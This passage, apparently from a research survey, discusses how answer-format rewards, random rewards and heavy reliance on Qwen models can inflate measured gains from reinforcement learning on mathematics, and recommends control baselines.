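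Answer format is another possible cause of measured gains. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, cites a finding that rewarding a model only for putting its answer in a box produced about half as much gain on MATH-500 as the true reward. Lyu then re-scored the outputs of four published pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests in other subjects, the average gain was 22.5 points with common grading programs but only 4.0 points with a program that also read answers outside the box. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained differently, almost none of the gain came from format.

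These findings affect the measures in this section differently:

- **Exact rewards.** Cheng and colleagues used Qwen models only, including the one that improved with random rewards, and ran no random or format-only control. Their gains over the untrained models could therefore have other causes. The differences between their rewards are more informative, because any benefit from training in general should appear in every run.
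- **Audit correction.** A general benefit of training can't explain the gap between 2.2 and 95.2 percent, since both runs used GRPO on the same newly made task.
- **Limits on search.** No training took place, so the equivalent control is a PRM with meaningless scores. Joo and Klabjan came close to this by adding what they call extreme noise on 100 problems. Search with the similarity penalty lost only 5.4 percent of its accuracy, so most of that accuracy evidently didn't depend on the PRM's scores.

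Two earlier experiments included something like a format-only control, with opposite results. In Cai and colleagues' work on differential equations, training with a reward for valid output alone produced most of the success rate achieved with the full reward. In the risk-of-bias task, training with a reward for only the right questions was barely better than no training.

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting random-reward and format-reward baselines, using more than one model family, and testing on problems newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.
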